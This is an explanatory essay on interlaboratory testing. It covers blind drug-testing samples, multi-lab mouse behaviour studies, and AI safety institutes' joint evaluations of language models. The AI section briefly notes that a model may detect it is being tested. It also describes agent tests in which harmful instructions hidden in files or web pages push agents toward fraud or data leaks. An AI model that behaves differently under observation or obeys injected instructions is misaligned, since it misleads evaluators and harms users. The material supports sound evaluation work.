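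In 1989 Frings, Battaglia and White published a blind study of 31 laboratories, which achieved 97% accuracy and no false positives. The gap between the laboratories' open and blind performance can't have been large, since a perfect open score would have been only three points higher. Willette reports that the armed forces were sending their laboratories 36 disguised samples every week, 24 clean and 12 containing drugs. A laboratory had to get 90% of the positive samples right and report no false positives. After a single false positive it had to stop reporting results and retest every positive from the two weeks before and after. The military laboratories handled more than 200,000 specimens a month, and by 1986 they had gone three years without a false positive on a quality control sample.

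The chemistry was one of several things that had changed since the CDC studies. In the early 1970s, military laboratories relied largely on thin-layer chromatography, in which a technician put a drop of extract on a coated plate, let it spread, sprayed it with chemicals and judged the colour and position of the spot. According to the National Laboratory Certification Program, there was no cutoff and accuracy depended on the technician's skill. Later laboratories screened with immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect a drug, and confirmed positives by a second method such as gas chromatography with mass spectrometry. Willette notes that most of the laboratories in the CDC studies lacked the technology that was available by 1986.

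The consequences of an error had changed too. A methadone clinic might discuss a surprising result with the patient, but an employer might dismiss the person tested, who could then sue. Laboratories therefore had a strong reason to avoid false positives in particular.

The improvement was probably real, but the studies can't show how large it was. The CDC study covered a small, selected group of laboratories that served treatment clinics. The 1988 pilot used volunteers, which may perform better than other laboratories. The samples also differed, and a laboratory that reliably detects a large dose may miss a small one.

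The figures also measure different things. The CDC study reported misses for each drug, whereas an accuracy of 97% can include correct negatives. There were no false positives, so all the errors behind the 97% figure were misses. If half of the results should have been positive, laboratories missed 6% of those positives, but if only one in five should have been, they missed 15%. In the second case, a laboratory that reported every sample as negative would have been 80% accurate.

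### Blind samples in federal programmes

The rules for drug-testing federal employees came into force in April 1988. Some commenters on the draft considered its laboratory standards redundant because federal standards for medical testing already existed. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (1988) replied that the medical standards did not address blind testing, cutoffs or several other matters that an employee's rights depended on. It therefore set up a separate certification programme. The programme sends certified laboratories samples they know are tests, and each federal agency must also send disguised test samples along with its employees' urine.

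At first, 10% of an agency's samples had to be blind. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (1994) set out a proposal, made after five years of experience, to reduce this to 3%, with a maximum of 100 a quarter. The aim was to save money without weakening the check on laboratories. The minimum is still 3% in the text reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *subpart j blind samples submitted by an agency*.

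A hundred samples are too few to measure rare errors well. Suppose 80 of them are clean, and the laboratory wrongly reports a drug in one of every 50 clean samples. The chance that all 80 come back negative is 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20%. An agency could therefore see no false positives from a laboratory that would falsely accuse 20 of every thousand innocent employees if no later check caught the errors. Combining the results of many agencies gives a much better estimate of the error rate.

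Transport employers were similarly required to send in blind specimens, with the usual paperwork and a fictitious donor's name. The Department of Transportation (2017) abolished the requirement from January 2018 because, according to National Law Review, blind specimens had revealed no false positives in 25 years.

That is a strong record on the error that employees fear most, but it doesn't cover false negatives, which were the main problem in the CDC study and the 1988 pilot. A laboratory that missed half of all drug users could have had the same record. The rules for the nuclear industry address this by requiring operators to send blind samples every quarter. About 10% of these must have concentrations chosen to test whether the laboratory limits false negatives, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

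### Open samples treated like patients' samples

Hospitals and other medical laboratories follow different rules, known as CLIA, which rely on open proficiency tests. The rules are meant to make laboratories treat the samples as if they were blind. Under the current text in the eCFR, the usual staff must test the samples by the usual method, alongside patients' samples and only as many times as they would test a patient's. The analyst and the laboratory director both sign a statement that this was done.

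The limit on repeats matters because averaging reduces random error. Suppose a laboratory's results scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 5%, and the test accepts anything within 8%. A single measurement falls outside that limit about 11% of the time. If the laboratory measures the sample four times and reports the average, the standard deviation halves to 2.5%, and the laboratory fails only about once in 700 tests. But about one in nine patients whose samples were measured once would still get a result off by more than 8%.

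Laboratories must also not discuss their results with one another before the deadline, even if they are two sites of the same organisation. Otherwise they could agree on an answer, and their matching results would be little evidence of how well each one measures.

The strictest rule forbids a laboratory to send a proficiency sample to another laboratory for analysis, because the score is meant to measure the laboratory's own work. A laboratory that does this intentionally can lose its certification for at least a year. The rule sometimes conflicts with the instruction to treat the sample like a patient's. Many laboratories routinely send certain patients' samples elsewhere for a confirmatory test, but they must stop before that step with a proficiency sample. Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, tells laboratories never to send one out, even if they routinely do so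 with patients' specimens. CLIA allows a milder penalty for a first violation if the laboratory followed its normal written procedure for further testing.

These rules prohibit the most obvious kinds of special treatment, and an inspector can use the records to check whether some of them were followed. They can't stop an analyst from taking more care with a sample that is recognisably a test, and a signed statement is weak evidence that nobody took more care.

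### What an open test can establish

An open test shows what a laboratory can do when it is trying. A failure is stronger evidence about the laboratory's everyday work than a pass, because a laboratory that can't find a drug when it knows someone is checking is unlikely to find it on an ordinary day.

Open samples can also expose faults that more care would not fix. The Department of Health and Human Services once sent laboratories a special set of performance samples containing ephedrine and similar ingredients of over-the-counter medicines, and 2% of the results showed a signal for methamphetamine. Because the method could confuse these substances, the Department kept a rule that laboratories may report methamphetamine only if they also find enough amphetamine, which the body makes from methamphetamine. Boone and colleagues found that visiting a laboratory with well-characterised samples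 was a very effective way to locate the source of its errors. A blind sample can't be used this way, because watching the analyst at work would reveal the test.

Forensic laboratories have recently returned to blind testing. *Blind testing in firearms* describes research suggesting that analysts may behave differently during a proficiency test than in casework, and warns that open tests may inflate accuracy rates. AI evaluators face a further difficulty, because the model they are examining may itself detect the test. Houston's forensic laboratory now runs blind tests in toxicology, firearms, fingerprints and several other fields. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the laboratory first studied how evidence normally reaches each section, so that its invented cases would look real. These cases test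 the whole process from the arrival of the evidence onwards. The laboratory still takes the annual open tests that its accreditation requires, and it needs them to compare its results with those of other laboratories, which do not receive its invented cases.

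## Mouse behaviour in several laboratories, where the quantity has to be drawn out

A urine sample contains the same amount of a drug whoever analyses it, but how active or anxious a mouse is may depend on the room and the person holding it as well as the test. To find out what a gene does, neuroscientists disable it in some mice, called knockouts, and test whether they behave differently from ordinary mice.

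One advantage of mice for comparing laboratories is that animals of an inbred strain are virtually genetically identical. Kafkafi, Agassi and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility and replicability of rodent phenotyping in preclinical studies*, count this among the main reasons for working with rodents. A supplier can send the same strain to several laboratories, much as the Geel institute sent out bottles of the same rice.

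### Eight strains in three laboratories

Laboratories that tested the same mouse strains sometimes published conflicting results, but they also used different equipment and procedures, so the cause of the conflict was unclear. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of Mouse Behavior*, removed those differences as far as they could. They ran six tests at the same time in Albany, Edmonton and Portland on eight strains: six inbred strains, a hybrid cross, and a knockout lacking one serotonin receptor. Each laboratory tested 128 mice, 16 of each strain, for 384 in all across the three sites.

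The laboratories matched the apparatus, food, bedding, number of mice per cage, cage-changing days and age at weaning. Everyone wore gloves to handle the mice. Testing began on 20 April 1998 between 8.30 and 9.00 local time at all three sites. Many researchers believed that shipping changes behaviour, so half the mice had grown up on site and half had been shipped in five weeks earlier, but this made almost no difference.

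On the first day each mouse spent 15 minutes in an open box that recorded its movements. On the second day it spent five minutes on a plus maze, a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones. Researchers treat a long time spent in the open arms as a sign of low anxiety. The mice then had to balance on a rotating rod, swim to a visible platform, and go back into the box after an injection of cocaine. Finally, for four days, they could drink either water or 6% alcohol.

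The researchers had to abandon the rod test. University at Albany's *Multi-Center Trial of a Standardized Battery of Tests of Mouse Behavior*, the study's supplement, explains that shortly before the start they noticed that the rods' surfaces differed, so they covered them all with sandpaper. A mouse was supposed to keep shifting its position as the rod turned, and to fall off when it could no longer keep up. With sandpaper to grip, some mice instead wrapped themselves around the rod and stayed on for 30 to 70 seconds rather than 5 to 20. One strain did this often and another rarely, and the share of such trials ranged from 11% to 29% between laboratories. Making the rods more alike had given the mice a second way to stay on, so their times no longer measured balance.

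### Strain, laboratory and the interaction between them

Researchers sometimes took it on faith, according to University of Alberta's *Mouse Behaviour*, that a change of laboratory would shift the average score but leave the pattern of differences between strains intact. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose strain P covers 50 metres and strain Q 30 metres in one laboratory, and 60 and 40 metres in a second. All the mice in the second laboratory are 10 metres more active, but the strains still differ by 20. In a third laboratory, both strains cover 45 metres and the difference is gone. Statisticians treat each result as a sum:

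result = overall mean + strain effect + laboratory effect + interaction + individual variation

The laboratory effect is the shift that all strains in a laboratory share, and the interaction is any further shift specific to one strain there. A laboratory can correct for the shared shift by testing a reference strain alongside the others, as virologists did with the WHO antibody standard, but the correction fails when there is an interaction. If the third laboratory used Q as its reference strain, it would find that its Q mice ran 15 metres further than the first laboratory's, subtract 15 from P's 45, and report 30 metres where the first laboratory found 50. A calibrator that isn't commutable causes the same kind of error.

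The table shows how much of the variation each factor accounted for in the 1999 study. Crabbe and colleagues calculated each share as if that factor were the only one in the experiment, so the rows don't add up to 100%. A dash means the effect did not reach their threshold for significance (p < 0.01).

| Measure | Strain | Laboratory | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in the box | 60% | 16% | 6% |
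| Vertical movements in the box | 79% | 28% | – |
| Change in activity after cocaine | 34% | 5% | 9% |
| Entries into arms of the plus maze | 39% | 33% | 21% |
| Time in the open arms | 8% | 21% | 7% |
| Time to reach the platform | 22% | – | – |
| Alcohol drunk | 48% | – | – |
| Body weight | 41% | 20% | 7% |

Strain affected every measure. In all three laboratories, A/J mice were relatively inactive, C57BL/6J mice were very active and drank alcohol readily, and DBA/2J mice avoided alcohol. The swimming test figures exclude A/J mice, most of which stayed close to the wall and never reached the platform.

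Other differences depended on the laboratory. The strain 129/SvEvTac was much less active in Albany than at the other two sites. The hybrid mice responded strongly to cocaine only in Portland. The knockouts are the most worrying case, since a researcher would normally compare them with ordinary mice in a single laboratory. On the plus maze, they were more active than ordinary mice in Portland, no different in Edmonton, and if anything less active in Albany, so researchers working separately at the three sites could have published different accounts of what the missing receptor does.

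For time in the open arms, the usual measure of anxiety, the laboratory accounted for more of the variation than the strain did. Repeatability within each laboratory was also poor, which left little chance of different laboratories ranking the strains alike. Each site had tested its mice in two groups a week apart, and the correlation between the strains' average scores in the two groups was only 0.26 to 0.52, compared with 0.74 to 0.97 for activity in the box.

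In Edmonton, mice of every strain spent more time in the open arms. The experimenter there was highly allergic to mice and wore a respirator throughout. This might have affected the mice, but so might the tap water, humidity or room layout, which the researchers had not matched across laboratories. Crabbe points out in *Plenary Lecture* (National Research Council, 2004) that such interactions occur even when nobody can identify their source. Identical strains and an identical protocol did not guarantee identical results, because the mice were also responding to conditions the protocol did not specify.

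The most reassuring result came from the alcohol drinking test, on which the laboratories agreed closely. The mice took this test in their home cages over several days, with hardly any handling. But none of the three laboratories reproduced a 1996 finding by Crabbe's group that knockouts drank much more than ordinary mice, even though that finding had held up in four replications. Agreement among laboratories working at the same time didn't ensure agreement with results from other occasions.

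Body weight is a useful control, because weighing a mouse doesn't require it to perform a task. It also showed a laboratory effect and a small interaction, although the mice ate the same food. Crabbe and colleagues suspected that traits other than behaviour would be affected to a similar extent.

### Why more mice don't solve the problem

Crabbe and colleagues concluded that very large differences between strains are robust, but that smaller ones, such as the effects of most knockouts, may depend on the laboratory. Another invented example shows why. Suppose individual mice of one strain vary with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and a laboratory tests 16 mice of each of two strains. The standard uncertainty of the difference between the averages is √(10²/16 + 10²/16), or about 3.5 metres. If the true difference also varies from laboratory to laboratory, with a standard deviation of 6 metres,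 the result's uncertainty as an estimate of what laboratories in general would find is √(3.5² + 6²), or about 7 metres.

With 160 mice per strain, ten times as many, the uncertainty would fall only to 6.1 metres, because extra mice in the same room don't average out the effect of the room. Three laboratories with 16 mice per strain each would reduce it to 4 metres. A difference of 30 metres would be convincing in any of these designs, but 6 metres would be doubtful in all of them. A single laboratory that ignored the interaction would state its uncertainty as 3.5 metres, or 1.1 with 160 mice per strain, and could very confidently report a difference that exists only in that laboratory.

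Crabbe and colleagues therefore advised researchers to repeat small effects in their own laboratory first, then, if possible, test the strains in several laboratories and with several tests of the same trait. Later work partly supported both parts of their conclusion. MacKay and Anholt (2007) describe a follow-up by Wahlsten and others in which strain differences were again highly significant. The interactions averaged 17% of the size of the main effects for activity and 18% for alcohol preference.

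### Whether to standardize more or less

One response was to ask for stricter standardization. If mice differ less in age, housing and treatment, their scores vary less and an experimenter needs fewer mice to detect an effect, which is also an ethical advantage. If laboratories copy one another's conditions, their results should also agree better. Van der Staay and Steckler argued for this in *The fallacy of behavioral phenotyping without standardisation* (2002).

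The title reversed Hanno Würbel's phrase "standardization fallacy", from two years earlier. Würbel argued that laboratories can't copy each other's conditions exactly, since each has its own staff and building. A laboratory that makes its own conditions more uniform measures more precisely what happens under those conditions, but its results may become harder to reproduce elsewhere. Suppose strain P explores a new object for 10 seconds longer than strain Q at 8 weeks of age, but for 2 seconds less at 16 weeks. A laboratory that uses only young mice will report a difference of 10 seconds, and one that uses only older mice will report −2 seconds. If both used equal numbers of each age, both would find a difference of about 4 seconds, and they could also see that age matters.

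Würbel and colleagues called this deliberate variation heterogenization. Joseph Garner, who took part in the work, told a reporter that people have the "draconian idea that we can control all variation" only with laboratory animals (interview in BioEd Online). *Can animal data predict human outcome?* describes how the team first regrouped mice from an existing multi-laboratory study to imitate experiments with mixed conditions. The analysis suggested that standardization was a cause of poor reproducibility. Critics objected that it was retrospective and that varied experiments might be impractical.

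The group then ran a new experiment four times (Richter, Garner, Auer and colleagues, 2010, *Systematic variation improves reproducibility of animal experiments*). Each run had a standardized version and a version in which the researchers varied the age of the mice and the objects in their cages. In the varied version, the differences between strains were almost perfectly reproducible from run to run.

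Critics disputed this on statistical grounds in the same journal in 2013. The group had compared the two designs by calculating how much the strain differences varied between runs for each of 36 measures of behaviour, and had treated the 36 results as independent. But the measures were related, because a mouse can't explore the edge and the centre of a box at the same time, and a bold mouse tends to be bold in every test. If the 36 measures contained only as much information as nine independent ones, the standard error would be too small by a factor of √(36/9), or two. The critics grouped related measures together, repeated the comparison, and detected no difference between the designs. The journal also published a second reanalysis, to which Würbel, Richter and Garner (2013) replied.

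By then the group had tried the idea in six laboratories in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011) report in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* that each laboratory tested 64 female mice of two strains, C57BL/6 and DBA/2. In the standardized half of the experiment, every mouse was 12 weeks old and had nesting material. In the varied half, the mice were 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or climbing structures.

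Richter and colleagues measured the interaction with an F-ratio, which is the variation due to the interaction plus the residual variation, divided by the residual variation. It would be about 1 if strain differences were the same in every laboratory. The ratios they list for 29 measures average 6.3 for the standardized design and 4.8 for the varied one. The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.049), and was no longer significant once they allowed for the position of the cages in the rack (p = 0.076). The objection about related measures applies here too, and it makes the p-value of 0.049 unconvincing. In both designs, 24 of the 29 measures showed a significant interaction. Richter and colleagues concluded that their form of variation was too weak to make up for the differences between laboratories.

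Some differences between strains changed direction from one laboratory to another. Observers counted by hand how often mice on a raised circular track stretched forward while keeping their hind paws in place. In the standardized design, DBA/2 mice did this more than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen and less in Munich, while three other laboratories found no difference. Generous counting would raise the figures for both strains, so it alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

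However, this experiment is not a fair test of strict standardization across laboratories. Conditions were uniform within each laboratory, but the six used different food, lighting and experimenters. Three tested the mice in their active phase and three in their inactive phase. One laboratory set the barrier in a climbing test at 1 cm, and the others set it at 3 cm. The poor agreement shows what happens when each laboratory standardizes in its own way, which is common practice but not what advocates of shared standards want.

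Later evidence partly supports both standardization and deliberate variation. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior*, published in 2025, cites an experiment on drug effects in mice in which a shared protocol substantially reduced variation between laboratories, compared with each using its own. But in its own experiments on insects, which also used a shared protocol, the effect of a treatment depended on the laboratory for two species. After a meeting of specialists, Voelkl, Altman and colleagues (2020) recommended deliberate variation over rigorous standardization in *Reproducibility of animal research in light of biological variation*. It is less clear what to vary. *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* supports spreading an experiment over time, whereas a 2024 article in *Lab Animal* found that using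 mice from different breeding sites did not help.

The two positions are partly compatible. Laboratories can agree on equipment and procedure to remove avoidable differences, then vary conditions they could never match anyway. People on several sides of the argument, including Crabbe, Richter and Würbel, are co-authors of the paper by Kafkafi and colleagues, which describes poor replicability as widespread but not severe enough to discredit animal research as a whole.

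### A decision task in seven laboratories

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, needed mice in different places to behave alike so that it could combine their brain recordings. *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021) describes how seven laboratories in three countries trained mice on the same task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small steering wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct choice earned a drop of sugar water. The pattern ranged from obvious to invisible, so the researchers could measure how faint it had to be before a mouse made mistakes.

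The laboratories used the same hardware, software, training protocol and mouse strain, and reviewed the data together at regular meetings. They recorded the temperature, humidity, noise and light cycle but did not try to match them across laboratories.

Of the 206 mice that started training, 140 became proficient, taking 18 days on average and between 3 and 59 days individually. Learning speed differed significantly between laboratories (p < 0.001). The middle half of the mice finished within 8 days of one another in one laboratory and within 22 days in another. Laboratories still differed when learning was measured in trials instead of days.

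Once the mice were proficient, the laboratories no longer differed significantly in the mice's accuracy, sensitivity to faint patterns or preference for one side. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained a computer program to predict a mouse's laboratory from these three measures. It was right 12% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Some smaller differences remained, for example in how long the mice took over each choice.

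In a harder version of the task, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time, and the favoured side changed without warning. Ninety-eight mice mastered it. When the pattern was invisible, they chose the right about 28 percentage points more often in periods that favoured the right than in periods that favoured the left, and this shift did not differ significantly between laboratories.

Part of this agreement follows from the definition of a trained mouse. To count as proficient, a mouse had to meet limits on errors, sensitivity and side preference for three sessions in a row, the same measures the researchers then compared. Nearly a third of the mice never qualified. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a looser requirement, 80% correct on easy patterns with no limit on the other two measures, and the program still couldn't distinguish the laboratories.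 They also found that mice in all the laboratories gave similar weight to their previous choices, which was not a condition for passing the basic task. Selection therefore probably doesn't explain all of the agreement, though the agreement applies only to mice that learned.

The 1999 study also gave every mouse the same few minutes in the box or on the maze and compared what it did, whereas mice in the decision task trained until they reached a set standard, so differences between mice and laboratories could show up as extra days of training. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that a demanding task also gives a mouse less chance to do anything else. They suspect that the laboratories' experience affected how fast mice learned, while *How to Control Behavioral Studies for Rodents*, a 2021 commentary, points to differences in how people handled the mice. Neither explanation has been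 tested, and Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge they don't know which parts of their protocol were essential.

The seven laboratories used a single strain, so their study could not show whether differences between strains would also have been the same in every laboratory. A laboratory that trained knockout mice on this task would still need a second laboratory to find out whether the knockout's effect was specific to the first.

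## One AI model tested by several government institutes

An AI model is a file of numbers called weights, so copies of it can be exactly identical, whereas mice of an inbred strain are only nearly identical. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B. Meta, the model's developer, lets anyone download its weights. The tests were in effect a small round robin, and the proficiency test item needed no physical preparation or shipping.

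The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belonged, published the results that November. It called the exercise a pilot, intended more to learn how institutes could test a model together than to learn about Llama. The tests were harmless, and the network conceded that at least two of them were probably already so easy that they could not distinguish between good models.

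| Institute | GSM8K at first, % | GSM8K after debugging, % | SQuAD 2.0, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Standard deviation between institutes, points | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The network supplied the individual results, and the standard deviations in the last row are calculated from them. With only three institutes, each standard deviation is uncertain by about 50%. The American institute also ran a third test, in fourteen languages, but no other institute ran it, so its results could not be compared across institutes.

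### A mistake in arithmetic

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems. A script compares the model's final number with the correct one, and the score is the share of answers that match exactly. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question and had it write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, but their scores still differed by 6.5 points.

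To find out why, the institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found two causes. One was parsing, the way a script picks the answer out of the model's text. A script that looks for "18", for example, may mark a correct answer of "$18.00" as wrong. The other was the limit on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces. If the limit is too low, the text stops before the answer. After the institutes fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the standard deviation between institutes fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

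The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one. The network did not state what the ± means, and whether the two scores disagree depends on it. If the figures are standard uncertainties, the uncertainty of the gap is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or 0.78 points. The gap is then 2.05 times its uncertainty, just over the usual limit of two. If they are expanded uncertainties with a coverage factor of 2, the standard uncertainties are half as large, the gap is 4.1 times its standard uncertainty, and the two institutes clearly disagree. Singapore gave no ±, so its result can't be compared this way.

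The first reading is more likely. The public test set of GSM8K has 1,319 questions. A model that gets 96.4% of them right has a standard error of √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1319), or 0.5 points, and one that gets 94.8% right has a standard error of 0.6 points. Both match the published figures. The match is similar for SQuAD 2.0, which has a larger question set.

This kind of standard error describes how much the score might have changed with a different 1,319 questions of the same sort. It doesn't include differences between the institutes' set-ups. An unlucky choice of questions can't explain the gap between the institutes either, because they all used the same questions and it would have affected them all. The remaining 1.6 points amount to about 21 questions. The British institute may have lost them because it used different worked examples, since the two institutes that shared examples scored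 only 0.2 points apart.

### Three prompts and no mistake

SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension. The model answers questions about a passage and should say so when the passage doesn't contain the answer. This time the institutes deliberately used different prompts to see how much the differences mattered. The British institute gave basic instructions with no examples, and Singapore's gave basic instructions with four examples. The American institute gave no examples, but it spent extra time refining detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering.

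The American and British results differ by 9.4 points. Their combined uncertainty is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5, so the gap is 18.8 times as large. If the stated figures are expanded uncertainties, 18.8 is the E_n score, for which the limit is 1, and the gap is 37.6 standard uncertainties. The results disagree by far more than their uncertainties can explain, whether the ± figures are standard or expanded uncertainties.

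There was nothing to debug, because each institute had measured what its own prompt produced. The scoring shows how a prompt can have such an effect. SQuAD 2.0 uses an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the expected answer) with recall (the share of the expected words that the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer is "France" and the model replies "It is in France". Recall is 1 but precision is 1/4, so F1 is 0.4. An instruction to answer in as few words as possible would raise F1 to 1, even though the model understood the passage equally well both times. The American institute's advantage may have come partly from instructions like this and partly from the reasoning step. The institute changed both at once, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed.

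"Llama's score on SQuAD 2.0" is therefore an incomplete description, like "the length of the steel rod" without a temperature. Evaluators could make it more precise by prescribing the prompt. The score is then a method-defined measurand, like an NGSP percentage for HbA1c, and the three institutes measured three different quantities, possibly all correctly. Alternatively, evaluators could define the measurand as the highest score that a competent evaluator could get from the model. The American figure of 82.7% is then the best estimate, though only a lower bound, since more work on the prompt might have raised it. The other two figures are too low by at least 5.2 and 9.4 points.

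An AI hazard evaluator usually needs the second definition, because someone who wants to misuse a model can refine prompts too. The network was more neutral and said that the right amount of prompt engineering depends on the purpose of the test. It found it useful to report how the score varied across several strategies instead of choosing one.

### Why more runs would not have helped

Institutes commonly check a result by running the test again. Many also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, so that the model almost always gives the same answer. Under those conditions, Singapore's first set-up would have looked highly repeatable, scoring close to 89.9% every time, because the script would have rejected the same correct answers and the token limit would have cut off the same calculations.

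More questions would not have removed the gap on SQuAD 2.0 either, just as testing more mice in the same room doesn't average out the room's effect. Ten times as many questions would reduce an uncertainty of 0.5 points to 0.16, but the gap would still be about 9 points.

Comparing the institutes' scores showed that they differed, but not whether the cause was a mistake or a choice. The spread was 3.4 points where there had been a mistake and 4.7 where there had not. Somebody had to read the prompts, the code and the model's answers to find the cause. AI evaluators have an advantage over the rice laboratories because they can keep the complete record of a test and let another institute score it again.

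### Ten languages

The network's second exercise, in February 2025, was less of a round robin. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered topics such as privacy, crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the models in every language, and the members then graded the answers in the languages they knew.

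Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that both models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. It is hard to tell how much of that difference came from the models. Each institute graded only one to three languages, and most languages had few graders, so a strict grader could make the safeguards in one language look weaker than they were. A second institute ran the models only in Japanese and Mandarin. Japan and Australia repeated those tests to see whether a slightly different computing environment would change the results.

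The exercise also included hacking tasks, all of which the UK ran. Because of its experience in November, the network agreed on the prompts for these tasks before testing began, and it found this saved a lot of time afterwards.

### Hacking agents on a shared baseline

The third exercise, which the network announced in July 2025, tested agents, meaning models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. All ten members except the United States took part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

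For the hacking half of the exercise, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, anonymised as E and F, on two sets of puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent uses a command line to find a hidden string of text. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and InterCode has 79 that turned out to be much easier.

The three institutes started with the same settings: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running Bash commands and Python programs. Each institute then changed different settings. Together they tried four other temperatures, a limit of 5 million tokens, two other ways of prompting the agent, and a setup without one of the tools.

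Most of these changes made little difference. In the prompt comparison, run at a temperature of 1.0, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of InterCode attempts with the basic prompt and Model F in 56.5%. The alternative prompts lowered these figures by 1 to 6 percentage points, and the effect of prompting was not statistically significant. Agents that lost a tool usually worked around it, for example by running Bash commands from inside a Python program. The choice of puzzles mattered far more, as the same models succeeded in only about 10% and 8% of attempts on Cybench.

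Doubling the token limit hardly increased Model E's successes on Cybench either, even though the model had reached the limit in 81% of its failed attempts. It tended to repeat plans that had already failed. In the pilot, by contrast, a token limit had helped lower Singapore's score by 6.3 points. A limit affects the score only if the model would have used the extra tokens well, and Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may do so.

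Temperature mattered for one model, but the published accounts disagree about which one. The detailed results show Model E's performance falling as the temperature rose, while the recommendations at the end and UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, name Model F. The detailed results are more convincing because Model F ran with extra settings that excluded unlikely words, which would have reduced the effect of a high temperature.

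How the evaluator scores repeated attempts can matter more than any of these settings. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, it gets about 30% of the credit when the evaluator averages over attempts. If the evaluator instead gives full credit for at least one success in ten attempts, the agent has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting it. An attacker who can try again without being noticed is closer to the second case.

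### Results without the institutes' names

Three institutes ran the same models on the same puzzles with the same baseline settings, as an interlaboratory comparison requires. But Seah and colleagues give the hacking results by model, puzzle collection and setting, not by institute. Readers therefore can't calculate the spread between institutes or tell whether agreeing on a baseline had brought it below the 3.4 points seen in the pilot.

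The division of labour makes this a bigger problem, because different institutes changed different settings. Crabbe's group could separate the effect of a mouse strain from the effect of a laboratory because every laboratory tested every strain. If the institute that tried the alternative prompts had slower computers, and more of its attempts timed out as a result, the analysis could attribute the lower scores to the prompts. Seah and colleagues list terms in their statistical model for tokens, tools, prompts, temperature, the models and the puzzles, but none for the institute.

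A shared baseline can also hide mistakes that the institutes have in common. Seah and colleagues searched the records of failed InterCode attempts for phrases such as "Service unavailable", which suggest a fault in the test environment. Such phrases appeared in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle required a file from the internet that a person with an ordinary browser could reach but the agent could not. Both models failed it on all ten attempts. The instructions for another puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

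These faults could affect which model looks more capable. Model F failed 43.5% of its InterCode attempts in the prompt comparison. If the environment caused 40% of those failures, the model's true success rate would be 56.5 + 0.40 × 43.5, or about 74%. The same calculation for Model E gives 67.5 + 0.13 × 32.5, or about 72%, which would reverse the models' order. This is an extreme case, since a suspicious phrase in the record doesn't prove that the fault caused the failure, and Seah and colleagues believe the affected puzzles could still be solved another way. But they agree that the scores may be too low.

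If all three institutes used the puzzle with the wrong file name, their scores would all have been too low by a similar amount, and comparing the scores would not have revealed the error. Singapore's parsing problem was discovered in 2024 partly because the other institutes had written their own code.

### Judges that disagree with people

The other half of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Singapore ran two more models, A and B, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were innocent requests with a harmful instruction hidden in a file or web page that the agent had to read. People at the participating institutes graded the agents' behaviour, and two further models, C and D, graded it separately.

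The judge Model C disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of cases on average, ranging from 15% to 36% across languages. Model D disagreed on about 28%, ranging from 23% to 41%. When the judges disagreed with the human graders, they were mostly too lenient. For example, an agent might start on a malicious request and then stop to ask a question. The human graders counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges counted it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished.

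The judges' leniency varied by task, so evaluators could not apply one correction to all the results. On the Farsi tasks, Canada's graders found that when Model D disagreed with them, it was usually too lenient about fraud but more often too strict about sensitive information. For Mandarin, both judges were stricter than people. A correction worked out on one kind of task would make the results worse on another, much as a non-commutable calibrator makes blood test results worse.

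The human grades are also an imperfect reference. Graders disagreed about whether some tasks were malicious, such as a request to unblock a website, and some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to judge. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English tasks. In the other languages, a difference between two countries' results could come from the agents, the translation or the graders.

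### Singapore and Korea repeat each other's work

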